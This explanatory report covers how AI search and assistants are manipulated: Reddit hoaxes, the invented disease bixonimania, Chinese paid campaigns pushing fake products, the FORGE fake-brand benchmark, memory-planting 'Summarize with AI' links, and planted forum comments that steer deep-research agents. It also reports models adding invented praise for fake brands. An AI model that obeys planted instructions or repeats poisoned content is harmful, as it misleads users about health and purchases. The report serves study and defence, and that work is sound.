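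DuckDuckGo corrected the answer, said that someone had "deliberately tricked" Search Assist, and promised changes. In *Suchmaschinen-KI behauptet, Trump sei an Tollwut gestorben*, the Swiss journalist Schurter (2026) also describes targeted sabotage and attributes it to Reddit users who wanted to draw attention to AI's weaknesses.

Reddit told Gray that its recent improvements block 23 million views of spam a day and have caught about 25,000 fake posts and comments. It also cited a policy against AI-generated content that deliberately misleads people about real events. A rabies joke written by a person, in a group whose name makes its purpose clear, doesn't obviously break that rule. The joke also doesn't resemble the spam that a search for automated accounts would find.

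### Why one page can be enough

Few of the thousands of pages about making pizza discuss glue as an ingredient. Germain recalls another early AI Overview that, when asked how many rocks to eat each day, recommended at least one small one. Doctors have little reason to publish advice on this, so searches for it mostly return jokes. Hot-dog contests between technology journalists are another data void.

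The wording of a question can narrow the results further. A search for "When did Trump die of rabies?" favours pages that mention both Trump's death and rabies, and reputable newspapers don't routinely report that the president has not died of rabies. An assistant could have caught this hoax by considering what else would be online if the claim were true. A president's death would lead every news site in the world, so finding only one obscure article about it is strong evidence that it didn't happen. The same check doesn't work for the hot-dog ranking, because a real contest of that kind might well be covered by only one blog post.

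Satire also depends on context that an excerpt can leave out. Search systems often pass a model selected passages, and the passage that best matches a question may contain no sign of the joke. The first bixonimania preprint, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania*, by the fictitious Izgubljenovic, Tippet and colleagues (2024), has an abstract that reads like ordinary medical research. According to the abstract, the condition affects about 1 in 90,000 people and a program can detect it with 92% accuracy. The clearest clue to the hoax is that the abstract gives the wavelength of blue light as 500–700 nanometres, a range that runs from green to red. A model given only this abstract would not receive the references to the Enterprise or Sideshow Bob.

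This doesn't fully excuse the chatbots' errors. The author's name and the fake university were easy to check, and a system that processed the full text of the paper, including its admission that it was made up, should have rejected it. The format may also have made the claims more persuasive. *'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease*, an article on nurse.org, quotes a researcher's comment in *Nature* that models hallucinate more when a text looks professional and resembles a doctor's writing.

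### From a chatbot's answer to a journal and back

In November 2024 the fake disease entered the medical literature. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024) reported on 250 patients at a hospital in India with periorbital melanosis (POM), the medical name for dark circles around the eyes. Patients with mild darkening averaged 3.1 hours of screen time, and those with severe darkening averaged 6.6. While discussing screens, the paper calls bixonimania "an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure", which would explain the pattern in the real patient data.

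The citation is to the second preprint, Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024), *Bixonimania*, whose subtitle describes it as a trial with "an r-BS design". The subtitle appears in full in the reference list, and neither the three dermatologists nor the reviewers at the journal, *Cureus*, removed it.

Osmanovic Thunström suspects that a chatbot supplied the reference. She told SEE Check, a fact-checking site, that the researchers "probably" asked an AI for rare conditions to include and checked that the source looked legitimate without reading it. SEE Check presents this as fact elsewhere in its article, but she was guessing. The researchers could also have found the preprint through an ordinary search for blue light and dark circles.

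People also repeat jokes as fact without AI. Retraction Watch (2025) covered the retraction of a case report about a young man with "ectopia cordis interna", or Tin Man syndrome, a condition from a 2015 satirical medical paper. The case report's writers had apparently copied the satire and could not produce documents to support their case.

Once the *Cureus* paper was out, chatbots could find a peer-reviewed article that treated bixonimania as real. Osmanovic Thunström says that this gave the disease more credibility in their answers, but the claim rests on her observation, and she has not published a count of answers before and after. A chatbot may also have helped produce the paper, which would complete a loop from a chatbot's answer to a publication and back to other chatbots' answers, but this is a guess.

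Even one completed loop would matter, because repeated claims can look like independent confirmation. Suppose a source is L times as likely to report a claim when it is true as when it is false. A reader who finds n independent sources should update as follows:

odds after reading = odds before reading × Lⁿ

If each independent source multiplies the odds by L = 5, three of them multiply the odds by 125. If two of the sources copied the third, they add no evidence, and the odds should rise only by a factor of 5. A system that counts the copies as independent overestimates the odds by a factor of 25. The preprint and the journal article on bixonimania amounted to one source, which was a joke. WKNA49 likewise added no evidence for the rabies story.

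Corrections were slow. *Cureus* retracted the paper on 30 March 2026, 16 months after publishing it. *Nature* described the experiment on 7 April. Three days later, the preprint server withdrew the second preprint, which had been online for 23 months, for "fabricated and non-authentic content". Several chatbots began to give correct answers after the *Nature* article, probably because a search for the disease now led to accounts of the hoax.

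### Whether anyone asks such questions

A sceptic could argue that these hoaxes succeeded because nobody cares about the answers. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that Google's data shows a flat line for searches on the hot-dog topic. If the only people asking are journalists checking whether the trick worked, a wrong answer misleads nobody.

This is a good objection to the hot-dog ranking, and probably to the rabies story if users had to mention rabies first. It is much weaker for medicine, where people describe unusual symptoms because they don't know what they have. According to the nurse.org article, more than 40 million people use ChatGPT for health information. If one in 10,000 of them asked about sore eyelids and screen time, that would be 4,000 people. Rare questions like this can together make up a large share of what people ask.

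Most of those 4,000 would probably never have heard of bixonimania, because Osmanovic Thunström had to rule out the common conditions first. According to the nurse.org headline, ChatGPT diagnosed the disease "to Thousands", but her own account includes no count of users and mentions no patient who came to harm. Her experiment shows that a chatbot can introduce a fake disease to people who have never heard its name, if they keep asking. Germain found an AI answer about a medical product that relied on a fake study a company had put online, and the motive in that case was clearer.

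The four episodes don't show how often such hoaxes succeed, because nobody counted the failures. The Reddit group has published many stories, including one in which Zohran Mamdani was president, but the press mostly covers the one that worked. There is also no count of how often each assistant gave the false answer when different people asked the same question.

The episodes also lack a proper control. Invented details partly make up for this, since no model would independently produce Sergeant Danny Chen or a presidential death on 7 June, so the planted pages very likely caused those answers. The same inference fails for a vaguer claim, such as that one real laptop is better than another, because a model might make that claim anyway. Controlled experiments with fake brands avoid this problem.

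Tests with a fixed set of questions are less alarming than the anecdotes, at least for foreign propaganda. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), an experiment with the ratings company NewsGuard, chatbots mostly pushed back against false stories that foreign states had spread. AI search summaries did worse but still pushed back more often than not. However, fact-checkers often cover state propaganda, while an invented eye disease went two years without a fact-check.

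## Fake products recommended by AI assistants

The hoaxes in the previous cases earned their makers nothing. Businesses have a stronger motive to deceive chatbots, because a recommendation can bring them sales. In China, an industry offers to arrange such recommendations for a fee. On 15 March 2026, the annual consumer rights programme of the state broadcaster CCTV showed how this industry works.

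*3·15晚会曝光!有人向AI“投毒”,你搜索的答案可能是广告*, the broadcaster's own account republished by Huanqiu, describes a demonstration in which an industry insider bought a program called the Liqing GEO Optimization System from an online shop. He invented a smart wristband, the Apollo-9, with "quantum entanglement sensing" and "black hole-level battery life". The program wrote more than ten promotional articles with fake customers and ratings, and posted two of them on accounts he had prepared. Two hours later, he asked a chatbot about the Apollo-9. It repeated the invented features and suggested the wristband for older people, using one of the new articles as its source.

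Over the next three days he posted 11 more articles: eight "expert" reviews, two industry rankings and one customer review. He then asked chatbots to recommend a smart health wristband, without naming a product, and two of them listed the Apollo-9 near the top.

Chatbots took three days and about a dozen articles to recommend the fake product unprompted. An earlier result, often described as a recommendation within hours, was less impressive because the question named the product and nothing else on the web mentioned it.

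According to Sing Tao Headline's *AI植入广告︱百元可上生成式引擎推荐榜 虚假机构排名越名牌* (2026), reporters at The Paper, a Chinese news site, paid a GEO firm 100 yuan (about $14) to promote an invented cosmetic clinic. Half a day later, a major chatbot ranked it first among reliable clinics in one district of Wuxi. In a second test, an invented maker of heart supplements outranked Swisse and other well-known brands less than four hours after the reporters paid.

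Sellers promise much more than this. One told CCTV that it had served over 200 clients in a year and could get any of them into the top three on any platform. Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026) describes firms that work for listed companies before earnings reports and guarantee that 80% to 90% of investors who ask a chatbot will see the company's preferred version. These are sales claims, and the usual evidence that a campaign worked is weak. According to an industry figure in Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026), providers ask a chatbot a question before and after the campaign, and consider the job basically done if the brand appears only the second time.

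Chatbots vary their answers to the same question, so one such pair shows very little. Search Engine Journal's *China Wrote The First GEO Rulebook After A TV Scandal* summarises a voluntary Chinese industry standard from September 2026 that sets a minimum of 30 runs. The standard also counts only questions about a category, such as wristbands, because when a question names a brand, the answer nearly always does too. That rule would exclude the Apollo-9's two-hour success.

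### How FORGE works

Neither the broadcast nor The Paper's test shows how often models fall for fake products. Luo and Chen's experiment with invented brand names was designed to measure this. Their benchmark, called FORGE (Fake Online Recommendations in Generative Environments), has four steps:

1. Choose 225 products, meaning kinds of thing to buy or visit, such as screen protectors or barbecue restaurants. There are 15 in each of 15 categories.
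2. Search the web for each one and save the first ten usable pages in their original order. Every model then gets the same frozen set.
3. In the top three pages, replace the most prominent real brand with a single invented one, such as "Lange phone". Leave the address, the ranking and the rest of the text alone.
4. Give all ten pages to a model and ask for recommendations, usually five.

An answer counts as fooled if it names the invented brand. The model's private reasoning doesn't count, so a model can consider the fake and reject it without penalty. The measure is:

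fooled rate = fooled answers / (number of models × number of products)

With 12 models and 225 products there were 2,700 answers. Of these, 1,154 named the fake, which gives an overall rate of 42.7%.

The invented names never appeared in answers based on the original pages, and they appeared in only five answers when the models had no pages. Luo and Chen traced all five to coincidence. Four came from an ordinary Chinese phrase meaning "and cloud", which uses the same characters as one of the invented brands.

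A check confirmed that the models were recommending the fakes, not warning people about them. The fake appeared in the numbered list in 99% of fooled answers and was listed first in 57%. Rewording the questions and instructions for two of the models changed their rates by less than six percentage points.

### Results with three altered pages, and with one

The table gives the share of answers that recommended the fake when the top three pages contained it. The last six models have open weights, which anyone can download.

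| Model | All categories | Phones and computers | Restaurants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.3% | 6.7% | 53.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.9% | 6.7% | 93.3% |
| o4-mini | 28.4% | 6.7% | 80.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.4% | 20.0% | 66.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.6% | 20.0% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.8% | 20.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 31.1% | 20.0% | 73.3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 36.9% | 13.3% | 86.7% |
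| Qwen3.5-9B | 45.8% | 26.7% | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.6% | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 73.3% | 40.0% | 93.3% |
| Ministral-3R | 73.8% | 60.0% | 86.7% |

Each figure for a single category comes from only 15 questions, so one answer changes it by almost seven percentage points. The averages for the categories are more reliable, at 22.8% for phones and computers and 81.7% for restaurants.

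A model's size and price seem to be poor guides to how well it resists recommending fake products. Luo and Chen conclude that larger models are often more vulnerable than smaller ones from the same family, but the evidence for this is thin. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended the fake product three times as often as Gemini 3 Flash, but Claude Opus 4.7 did slightly better than the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6.

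One altered page can be enough to get a fake product recommended, but usually it isn't. They tested this on the six open-weights models with 45 questions about phones, appliances and electronics. When only the first page contained the fake, GLM-4.6V-Flash and Ministral-3R each recommended it in 27% of answers, and the other four did so in 2% to 11%. When the altered page was anywhere from second to tenth, the average across the six models fell to between 1% and 4%, though GLM-4.6V-Flash still reached 13% with the page in third place.

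The models also did best in these three categories. One page about a restaurant would probably have a larger effect, but nobody has tested that.

The models recommended the fake brand much more often when it appeared on more pages. When it replaced the leading brand on all ten pages they were given, GLM-4.6V-Flash recommended it every time. Qwen3.6-27B did so in only 44% of answers, so its recommendations must have depended on something other than how often the name occurred.

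### Why restaurants are easier to fake than phones

How a model treats an unfamiliar name presumably depends on what it learned in training. If its training data covered nearly every phone maker, a phone brand it has never encountered is suspicious. An unfamiliar restaurant in Shenzhen is normal, though, if the data covered only a few dozen of the city's restaurants, because almost all the good ones would be missing from it.

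To test this, Luo and Chen asked the six open-weights models for recommendations without giving them any pages, and measured how far the models' lists of brands agreed. For two lists A and B, the agreement is the number of brands on both lists divided by the number on either:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Two lists of five brands score 4/6, or 0.67, if they share four brands, and 1/9, or 0.11, if they share only one. The researchers averaged the score over all pairs of models and all products in a category. High agreement probably means the models have all learned the same well-documented market, while low agreement may mean they are guessing.

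Categories with more agreement had lower fooled rates, with a fairly strong correlation of −0.65 across the 15 categories. Agreement still accounts for less than half of the variation in fooled rates (0.65² ≈ 0.42).

A second explanation is the variety of brands on the pages. Restaurant guides mention many different restaurants, so few real names recur across the ten pages, while the fake is prominent on three of them. In home appliances, the fake competes with a few large makers, such as Midea and Haier, that dominate the results. For the four models with enough data, the number of different brands in a category's pages predicted the fooled rate better than the models' own knowledge did, with average correlations of 0.69 and 0.57 in absolute value. Brand variety and weak model knowledge usually go together, since a market with hundreds of small sellers is also hard to learn, and FORGE can't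 fully separate their effects. Under either explanation, the local clinic in Wuxi was much easier to fake than a phone would have been.

The pattern also appears in English. In a smaller English test with ten products in each of three categories, the average fooled rate was 43% for smartphones, 58% for skincare and 87% for restaurants in San Francisco. The corresponding Chinese rates were 23%, 57% and 82%.

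Individual models were less consistent across languages. Gemini 3 Flash, the most resistant model in Chinese, recommended the fake smartphone brand in seven of ten English answers, while GPT-5.4 never did. Someone who picks an assistant from the Chinese ranking could therefore end up with a less resistant one for English questions.

### Reasoning and invented praise

Many models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Luo and Chen tested two models that let them switch this reasoning off, and both recommended the fake more often with it on. Qwen3.5-9B recommended the fake in 56.9% of answers with reasoning and 38.7% without it. For GLM-4.6V-Flash, the rates were 80.4% and 71.6%.

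This comparison doesn't match the paper's main test, where the same two models scored only 45.8% and 73.3% on the same 225 products, and the paper doesn't explain why. Measured against those figures, switching reasoning off helped by about 7 and 2 points. It probably does help, but how much is uncertain, and nobody ran the test on the closed models that most people use.

Longer reasoning also went with better answers in some cases. When one of the six open-weights models mentioned the fake but didn't recommend it, it typically wrote about 8,000 characters of reasoning, compared with about 1,400 when it recommended the fake. This doesn't prove that more reasoning would have prevented those recommendations, because a model that has already identified something odd about a brand has more to write about.

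Answers that recommended a fake product often included praise that wasn't in the altered pages. For example, when asked about screen protectors, Claude Opus 4.7 said that technical forums often recommended the invented brand Langyu and that it had survived drop tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro called it the "price-performance and reputation king". Across the benchmark, such phrases were 1.5 to 11 times as common in answers that recommended the fake as in answers that left it out.

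This matters because a reader will take a reference to forums as a sign that other people have tried the product. But models may write this way about anything they recommend, not only fakes. In the same answer, Claude praised the sales and reputation of the real brand it ranked first. A fair test would compare the invented praise for fake and real brands within the same answers.

### Four defences and their costs

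Luo and Chen tried four ways to keep the fake products out. They tested the first and third on all 12 models, and the other two on the six open-weights models.

| Defence | Effect on fakes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to be sceptical of unfamiliar brands | Fooled rate rose from 43% to 53% | More fakes than before |
| Keep only brands that the model also names without any pages | Removed 95% of fakes | Lost 68% of real recommendations |
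| Keep only brands that appear on at least four of the ten pages | Removed 90% of fakes | Lost 63% of real recommendations |
| Put professionally edited pages first and user-generated pages last | Removed 17% of fakes | No real recommendations discarded |

The sceptical instruction did the most harm to the closed models, whose average rate rose by 24 points. GPT-5.4 went from 21% to 51% and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 40% to 84%. Luo and Chen suggest that the instruction draws a model's attention to a name it would otherwise have passed over. There may be a simpler explanation in the wording. Models were told to mark down unfamiliar brands unless several independent sources supported them, and the fake appeared on three separate pages, all of them at the top. A model that followed the instruction closely could have concluded that the fake passed the test. Repeating the experiment with one altered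 page would help settle this, because the fake would then have no apparent support from other pages.

The second defence fails because it removes whatever the model doesn't already know, which is what people search the web to find. The same gaps in the model's knowledge make restaurants vulnerable. The defence would also shut out every honest new company. According to Beijing Youth Daily, many buyers of GEO services are small and new brands that chatbots rarely mention unprompted. The filter would make it even harder for them to appear by honest means.

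The four-page rule looks effective only because the researchers altered exactly three pages. When they lowered the threshold to three, the rule caught 2% of fakes and still discarded 49% of real recommendations. A seller who knew the rule could get past it by placing a fourth page in the top ten.

Reordering the pages is the most promising of the four, and FORGE may understate how well it works. Reordering corrected 219 fooled answers but led to 106 new ones, partly because the benchmark altered the top three pages regardless of site type. FORGE classifies only about a third of those pages as user-generated. The rest were on news sites, brand sites, shops or sites that couldn't be classified. Moving an editorially controlled page to the top doesn't help if that page also contains the fake.

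Reordering might work considerably better against a campaign that used only forum posts and personal blogs. It would do less against sellers who pay for space on professional-looking sites. The operator of the Liqing software told CCTV that some websites now publish hundreds of paid articles a day, for a few tens of yuan each.

### What FORGE leaves out

FORGE starts after the hardest part of a seller's work, because it assumes that the altered pages already rank at the top. The chance that a shopper sees a fake is a product of two chances:

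P(fake recommended) = P(pages reach the top) × P(model recommends it, given that they do)

FORGE measures how often assistants recommend a fake product once a seller's pages reach the top search results, but not how often the pages get there. If they took the top three places in one search in twenty, the average fooled rate of 42.7% would mean a fake in about 2% of answers. Luo and Chen call their results lower bounds because they didn't look for the most effective way to write a fake review. That is fair for the fooled rate, but it gives no lower bound on how often shoppers encounter fakes. The broadcast and The Paper's test show that such pages do sometimes reach the top results, at least for obscure products.

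The attack also works without the detail that an invented brand inherits from a genuine review. In a partial test of this on five products per category, the researchers replaced the top three pages with reviews that an AI had written from scratch, at new addresses on the same sites. The average fooled rate rose to 78%, compared with 38% when they only swapped the name in genuine reviews. Borrowed detail may even make the attack less effective, since a page about a famous phone still describes that phone after the name has changed.

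A third version kept the real brands and added one promotional paragraph, and the average rate at which models recommended the fake product fell to 25%. Real competitors on the page seem to help most models avoid the fake, although the paragraph also mentioned it less often than a full article would. Two models instead recommended the fake much more often than when only the name was changed, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 68% of answers and Claude Opus 4.7 in 61%.

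The models in FORGE could not search again. An assistant that looked up the Lange phone before recommending it would find no shops selling it and no complaints from owners, which would be good evidence that something was wrong. FORGE also does not compare the models with people. Someone who read the same ten pages about restaurants in an unfamiliar city might well pick the invented one too.

Most companies that pay for this kind of promotion sell real products. The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026) mentions a boiler maker in Qingdao that reportedly bought a six-month package and appeared at the top of several assistants' lists while the package ran. The boilers may have been good or bad. Invented brands are useful in experiments because recommending one is always wrong. But the more common harm is probably a mediocre product moving up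 a few places, which a fooled rate can't measure.

Search companies and regulators can act on the first factor by keeping paid articles out of the results or making them riskier to publish. 寻空 (2026) reports in *留给GEO的时间不多了 AI推荐需更可信* that on 17 October DeepSeek announced a search service that filters out GEO manipulation, and rightly points out that the announcement doesn't prove the filter can recognise every case. Corrections are slow enough to matter. A day after the broadcast, some users were still getting recommendations for the Apollo-9, although most chatbots have since begun to explain that it isn't real.

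The fines so far are small. In October 2026 the market regulator in Shenzhen fined a GEO provider 50,000 yuan (about $7,000) for inventing industry scores and spreading them on social platforms, according to ITHome's *给 AI 植入广告涉“虚假宣传”，深圳一家 GEO 服务商被市场监管局处以 5 万元罚款*. A Beijing regulator had fined another provider the same amount in June. By Caixin Global's figures, one listed company pays roughly 50,000 yuan for a quarter of managed answers about its earnings.

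### Hidden instructions in an assistant's memory

In February 2026, a month before the broadcast, Microsoft gave the name "AI Recommendation Poisoning" to a different way of influencing what assistants recommend, in which "Summarize with AI" buttons carry hidden instructions that plant entries in an assistant's memory. The two methods are easy to confuse. China Media Project's *AI Poisoning* (2026) describes the Chinese trade as embedding hidden instructions, but the Apollo-9 articles contained only false claims in ordinary prose.

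A planted review can reach anyone who asks about the product while the page ranks well, whereas a planted memory affects only the person who clicked the button but can influence many of their later conversations on other subjects. Giorgio Severi, a researcher at Microsoft, points out that this lasting effect also distinguishes memory planting from ordinary prompt injection, which acts once. The company needs to plant the entry only once, perhaps weeks before the user asks a question it affects.

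Microsoft's researchers found the practice while checking links in email traffic for signs of a different attack. Many of the links that opened an assistant with a prefilled prompt were harmless and only asked for a summary. About 50 distinct prompts also told the assistant to remember something. These came from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health, finance and legal services, and one of the companies sold security products. Some prompts went beyond asking for trust and tried to store a full sales pitch. Microsoft traced the trend to free tools that generate buttons with such links, which their makers advertise as a way to get a site cited more often.

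These figures probably understate the number of attempts, because they cover only links in the email Microsoft examined. An attempt works only if a visitor clicks the button, the assistant saves the entry, and the entry changes a later answer. Microsoft demonstrated the first two steps with a made-up website, which then appeared among an assistant's saved memories as a trusted source. It didn't publish a success rate for the real prompts or compare recommendations before and after. It also reports that several previously reported behaviours no longer worked in its own assistant, Copilot.

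FORGE shows how often models recommend a planted product under controlled conditions, but not how often shoppers encounter one. Microsoft found that real companies are trying to plant memories, but it did not establish whether anyone has received worse advice as a result.

Planted memories should be easier to find than fake reviews. The links that plant them have to contain an instruction to remember something, so a company's security team can search its email for assistant links that include words such as "remember" or "trusted source". A fake review contains no instruction and can read just like a real customer's opinion.

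## One forum comment that changes many research reports

FORGE gave each model a fixed set of ten pages, but a deep-research agent finds its own. The agent splits a question, such as which dating app suits a divorced man over 50, into narrower ones, runs a web search for each and keeps the passages that look useful. It often searches again based on what it found, then writes a report with citations. OpenAI and Google both offer such agents. Because a report draws on many searches, the good pages might be expected to limit the effect of a bad one.

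This works only if the searches return different pages. Tingwei Zhang, Harold Triedman and Vitaly Shmatikov of Cornell Tech showed in 2026 that the searches often return the same few pages, many of which anyone can edit or comment on. One sentence added to one of these pages can therefore affect reports on many related questions.

### Why many searches find the same pages

An agent searches for variations on one question, usually with one search engine. The engine will rank many of the same threads near the top for both "How to cancel Xfinity internet" and "Xfinity cancellation steps". Forums rank especially well. Columbia Journalism Review mentions a change to Google's algorithm that boosted sites like Reddit and Quora. By late 2024, Reddit appeared in 97.5% of Google searches for product reviews, according to an analysis cited by PPC Land (2026).

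A page's recurrence is the share of related questions for which an agent retrieves it:

recurrence = questions in the topic that lead the agent to the page / all questions in the topic

One agent in the study retrieved the same video for all 11 versions of a question comparing two vacuum cleaners, a recurrence of 1. Google's Gemini Deep Research cited one YouTube video 19 times across 33 questions about Xfinity, a recurrence of about 0.58 if each citation came from a different report. Most pages recur far less often. The researchers count a page as recurring if it comes up for at least two questions in a topic, so a recurrence of 0.06 (2 out of 33) can be enough. By that low standard, at least 10 of the 11 topics had a recurring user-generated page in every system they tested.

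User-generated pages made up 17% to 23% of everything these systems retrieved, and Reddit supplied more than half of them. The true share is probably higher, because the researchers counted only eight large platforms. That leaves out smaller forums such as Xfinity's customer forum, which the agents also cited.

Searching more can also increase the risk. If each search independently had a 10% chance of returning a particular page, an agent that ran ten searches would find it with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Real searches overlap, so the true figure would be lower. In the study, the system that retrieved the most pages per question, about 28, also retrieved the altered page most often.

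### Altered search results in a sandbox

The researchers started with 16 questions on 11 topics, including antivirus software, brunch in Detroit and which cryptocurrency to buy. An AI model reworded each one ten times, which made 176 questions including the originals. The researchers gave these to STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, three open-source research systems that wrote their reports with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

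For each system and topic, the researchers chose the user-generated page that had come up most often. Whenever a search returned that page, their software added about 13 words praising an invented product to the search engine's extract, which is normally about 25 words long. They didn't change the live web. In runs where no search returned the page, the agent saw no added text and the invented name never appeared in the report, so the added words caused every appearance of the name.

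In one example, the comment praised an imaginary dating app called SilverPath, and Co-STORM's report presented it as the top choice for divorced men over 50. A report on long-term investments described the non-existent BananaCoin as an "emerging" option alongside Bitcoin and Ethereum. The study's rates include every report that contains the invented name, from weak mentions like BananaCoin's to outright recommendations.

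### How often the fake reached a report

According to the study's results section, when a search returned the altered page, 38–51% of the reports named the fake product and 60–100% cited the page. The abstract wrongly calls the 38–51% figure a citation rate and gives it as a share "of the generated reports", without limiting it to runs in which a search returned the page.

The same two chances matter here as for FORGE's fakes:

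Pr(mention) = Pr(returned) × Pr(mention given returned)

With values close to the average of the three systems, this gives 0.65 × 0.45 = 0.29, so about 29% of reports would name the fake.

| System | Search returned the altered page | Report named the fake, given that it did | Report named the fake, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
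| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

Search Engine Land's *A 13-word edit can steer what deep-research AI agents recommend* correctly explains that the 38–51% range covers only cases where agents retrieved the page. Triedman gave Indicator, a publication on digital deception, a range of 20–40%, which fits the last column.

Even the rates in the last column are a little too high, because they leave out some of the 176 questions. STORM's 37.1% works out as 53 reports out of 143. The 33 missing questions match the number about supplements for building muscle and losing weight. For those supplement questions, almost no user-generated pages came up repeatedly in the agents' searches, so there was little worth altering. If the missing questions count as failures, STORM's rate falls to 30%.

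The systems differ mainly in how they select text. Co-STORM takes in every extract it retrieves, so it cited the altered page each time a search returned it. OmniThink keeps only the three passages that best match each section of its report, which filtered out some of the planted text. Altering three pages per topic instead of one raised the overall rates to 41% for Co-STORM, 46% for STORM and 33% for OmniThink.

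The rates also varied by topic. When a search returned the altered page, Co-STORM named a fake roadside assistance company in 67% of reports and STORM named it in all of them. For a fake cryptocurrency, the rates were 30% for Co-STORM and zero for STORM. The researchers suspect that models are less likely to accept an unknown cryptocurrency than an unknown towing firm. Similarly, the models in FORGE were more easily misled about restaurants than about phones. Each of these figures comes from a small number of runs, so the ranking of topics is only rough.

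### Full threads

The 13-word test assumes that the search engine would include the planted sentence in its extract. The researchers call their set-up conservative because they added the words at the end, but a new comment in a long thread would often not appear in a 25-word extract. A second test avoids this problem by using full Reddit threads from an archive, typically about 1,000 words long. The researchers added about 130 words to the end of up to three threads per topic. The planted text made up 0.5% to 3.9% of everything the agent retrieved.

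The fake still appeared in 30% to 53% of reports when a search returned an altered thread, and in 18% to 31% of all reports. The abstract again describes the 30% to 53% range as a citation rate. It also attributes that range to altering a whole subreddit (one of Reddit's topic forums), but the full-thread test altered only individual threads.

The study concludes that the surrounding text weakens the effect only modestly, but it compares three altered threads with one altered extract. The conditional rates in every system were 9–12 percentage points lower than with three altered extracts. The planted text was also ten times as long, so dilution may matter more than the study suggests. Even so, 18–31% is high for such a small share of the material, and these are probably the study's most realistic figures.

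### Supplements with little evidence behind them

After releasing a first draft, the researchers ran a larger test on medical supplements. They collected Reddit users' questions about compounds with little good evidence behind them. Many of these compounds were peptides, short chains of amino acids that some people inject in the hope of healing faster or ageing more slowly. The researchers had an AI model turn the Reddit questions into 460 questions for Co-STORM and planted praise for a compound that doesn't exist.

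A search returned the planted text for 99 of the 460 questions (21.5%), and 46 reports named the fake compound. That is 46.5% of those 99 reports and 10% of all reports. The 46.5% is close to Co-STORM's earlier 50.6%, so the overall rate was lower almost entirely because searches returned the planted text less often. These questions were much more varied than rewordings of a single question, which makes them closer to what real users would ask.

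An agent can make planted text more persuasive by combining it with real data. In one report, the agent cited a genuine statistic that 19% of users had found the original drug ineffective, then wrote that some of them had switched to the fake compound with better results. The planted comment had described only one person who switched, but the agent's wording made that invented anecdote look like part of the survey data.

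### Three kinds of defence

The simplest defence is to stop using user-generated sites. The researchers blocked Co-STORM from using the eight platforms, which removes this route by design. Co-STORM didn't search for replacements, so its reports drew on about 10 pages per question instead of 12.5. The researchers write in the abstract that blocking degrades the reports, but the measured loss is small. An AI grader's average score fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, and a measure of source variety fell from 0.604 to 0.585.

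The better argument against blocking is that these scores probably don't measure what a reader would lose. A report on cancelling Xfinity might still score well for coverage and relevance if it lost every account from people who had tried it. Blocking eight sites also doesn't protect against text planted on other sites, such as a company's own forum.

The researchers also tried to detect planted text before the agent could use it. They relied mainly on perplexity, a measure of how hard a passage is for a language model to predict. Older attacks on retrieval systems often used computer-optimised near-gibberish, which stands out because its perplexity is high. In this attack, an AI model wrote the planted sentences in smooth advertising prose, which was easier to predict than real users' comments. A filter that discards high-perplexity text would therefore remove the real comments and keep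 the advertisements.

Reversing the filter to flag unusually smooth text would not help much. In a test with 300 altered extracts and 300 genuine ones, the best of three such measures would have ranked an altered extract as more suspicious than a genuine one 67.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If planted comments are rare, most of the text it flagged would be genuine.

A language model could instead judge each passage directly. The researchers calculated that checking only user-generated pages would add 7–11% to the number of model calls, and checking every page would add 33–61%. They give no figure for how many planted comments this would catch. Since 7–11% is a modest increase, this defence needs a proper test more than the others do.

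Their last approach was to inspect the finished report. They measured how similar each affected report was to the clean report on the same question, on a scale where 1 means practically identical. These pairs scored 0.86 to 0.89, while clean reports on the same topic scored 0.72 to 0.80 when compared with one another.

This result is less informative than it looks because the clean reports answered different questions and were therefore bound to differ more. Comparing two clean reports on the same question would have been fairer. Even then, no measure of overall similarity is likely to detect one extra product, which barely changes a 500-word report.

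### Commercial agents

The researchers didn't attack OpenAI's or Google's agents because they considered it unethical to publish false recommendations on the live web. A test would have required this because the agents run their searches on the companies' own servers, where an outsider can't alter the results.

The researchers could only ask Gemini Deep Research and OpenAI Deep Research the same 176 questions and count the citations. Gemini cited user-generated pages 623 times out of 5,157 (12.1%), and in every topic it cited at least one of these pages for more than one question. OpenAI's agent cited them 3 times out of 748 (0.4%). Its searches may not return such pages, or it may read them and cite something else. In the second case, a planted comment could still influence the report, but readers would have no link to it.

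404 Media's headline, *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, therefore goes further than the experiment. The study shows that three open-source systems using a weak, now outdated model are easy to manipulate, and that Gemini's agent relies on the same kind of page. Newer models may be harder to manipulate, although recent commercial ones still recommended many of FORGE's fake brands.

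The study also didn't test whether a planted comment would stay online. Moderators delete promotional posts, and a search engine may take time to index the ones that remain. If only half of the comments stayed up long enough for an agent to find them, the 29% in the worked example would fall to about 15%.

### What forum moderators reported

Triedman told 404 Media that research agents in effect rely on outsiders, such as Reddit's volunteer moderators and Wikipedia's editors, to decide what is trustworthy. Some of those volunteers were already struggling when the researchers posted their study on 22 May 2026. Later that month, the moderators of r/biohackers, a large subreddit about supplements and experimental drugs, banned new standalone posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy and moved the subject into weekly threads.

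On 3 June, 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* reported that the moderators blamed companies that were using the forum to influence chatbots' answers. The spam the moderators described had been building up before the study came out, so the timing doesn't mean that the study prompted the ban.

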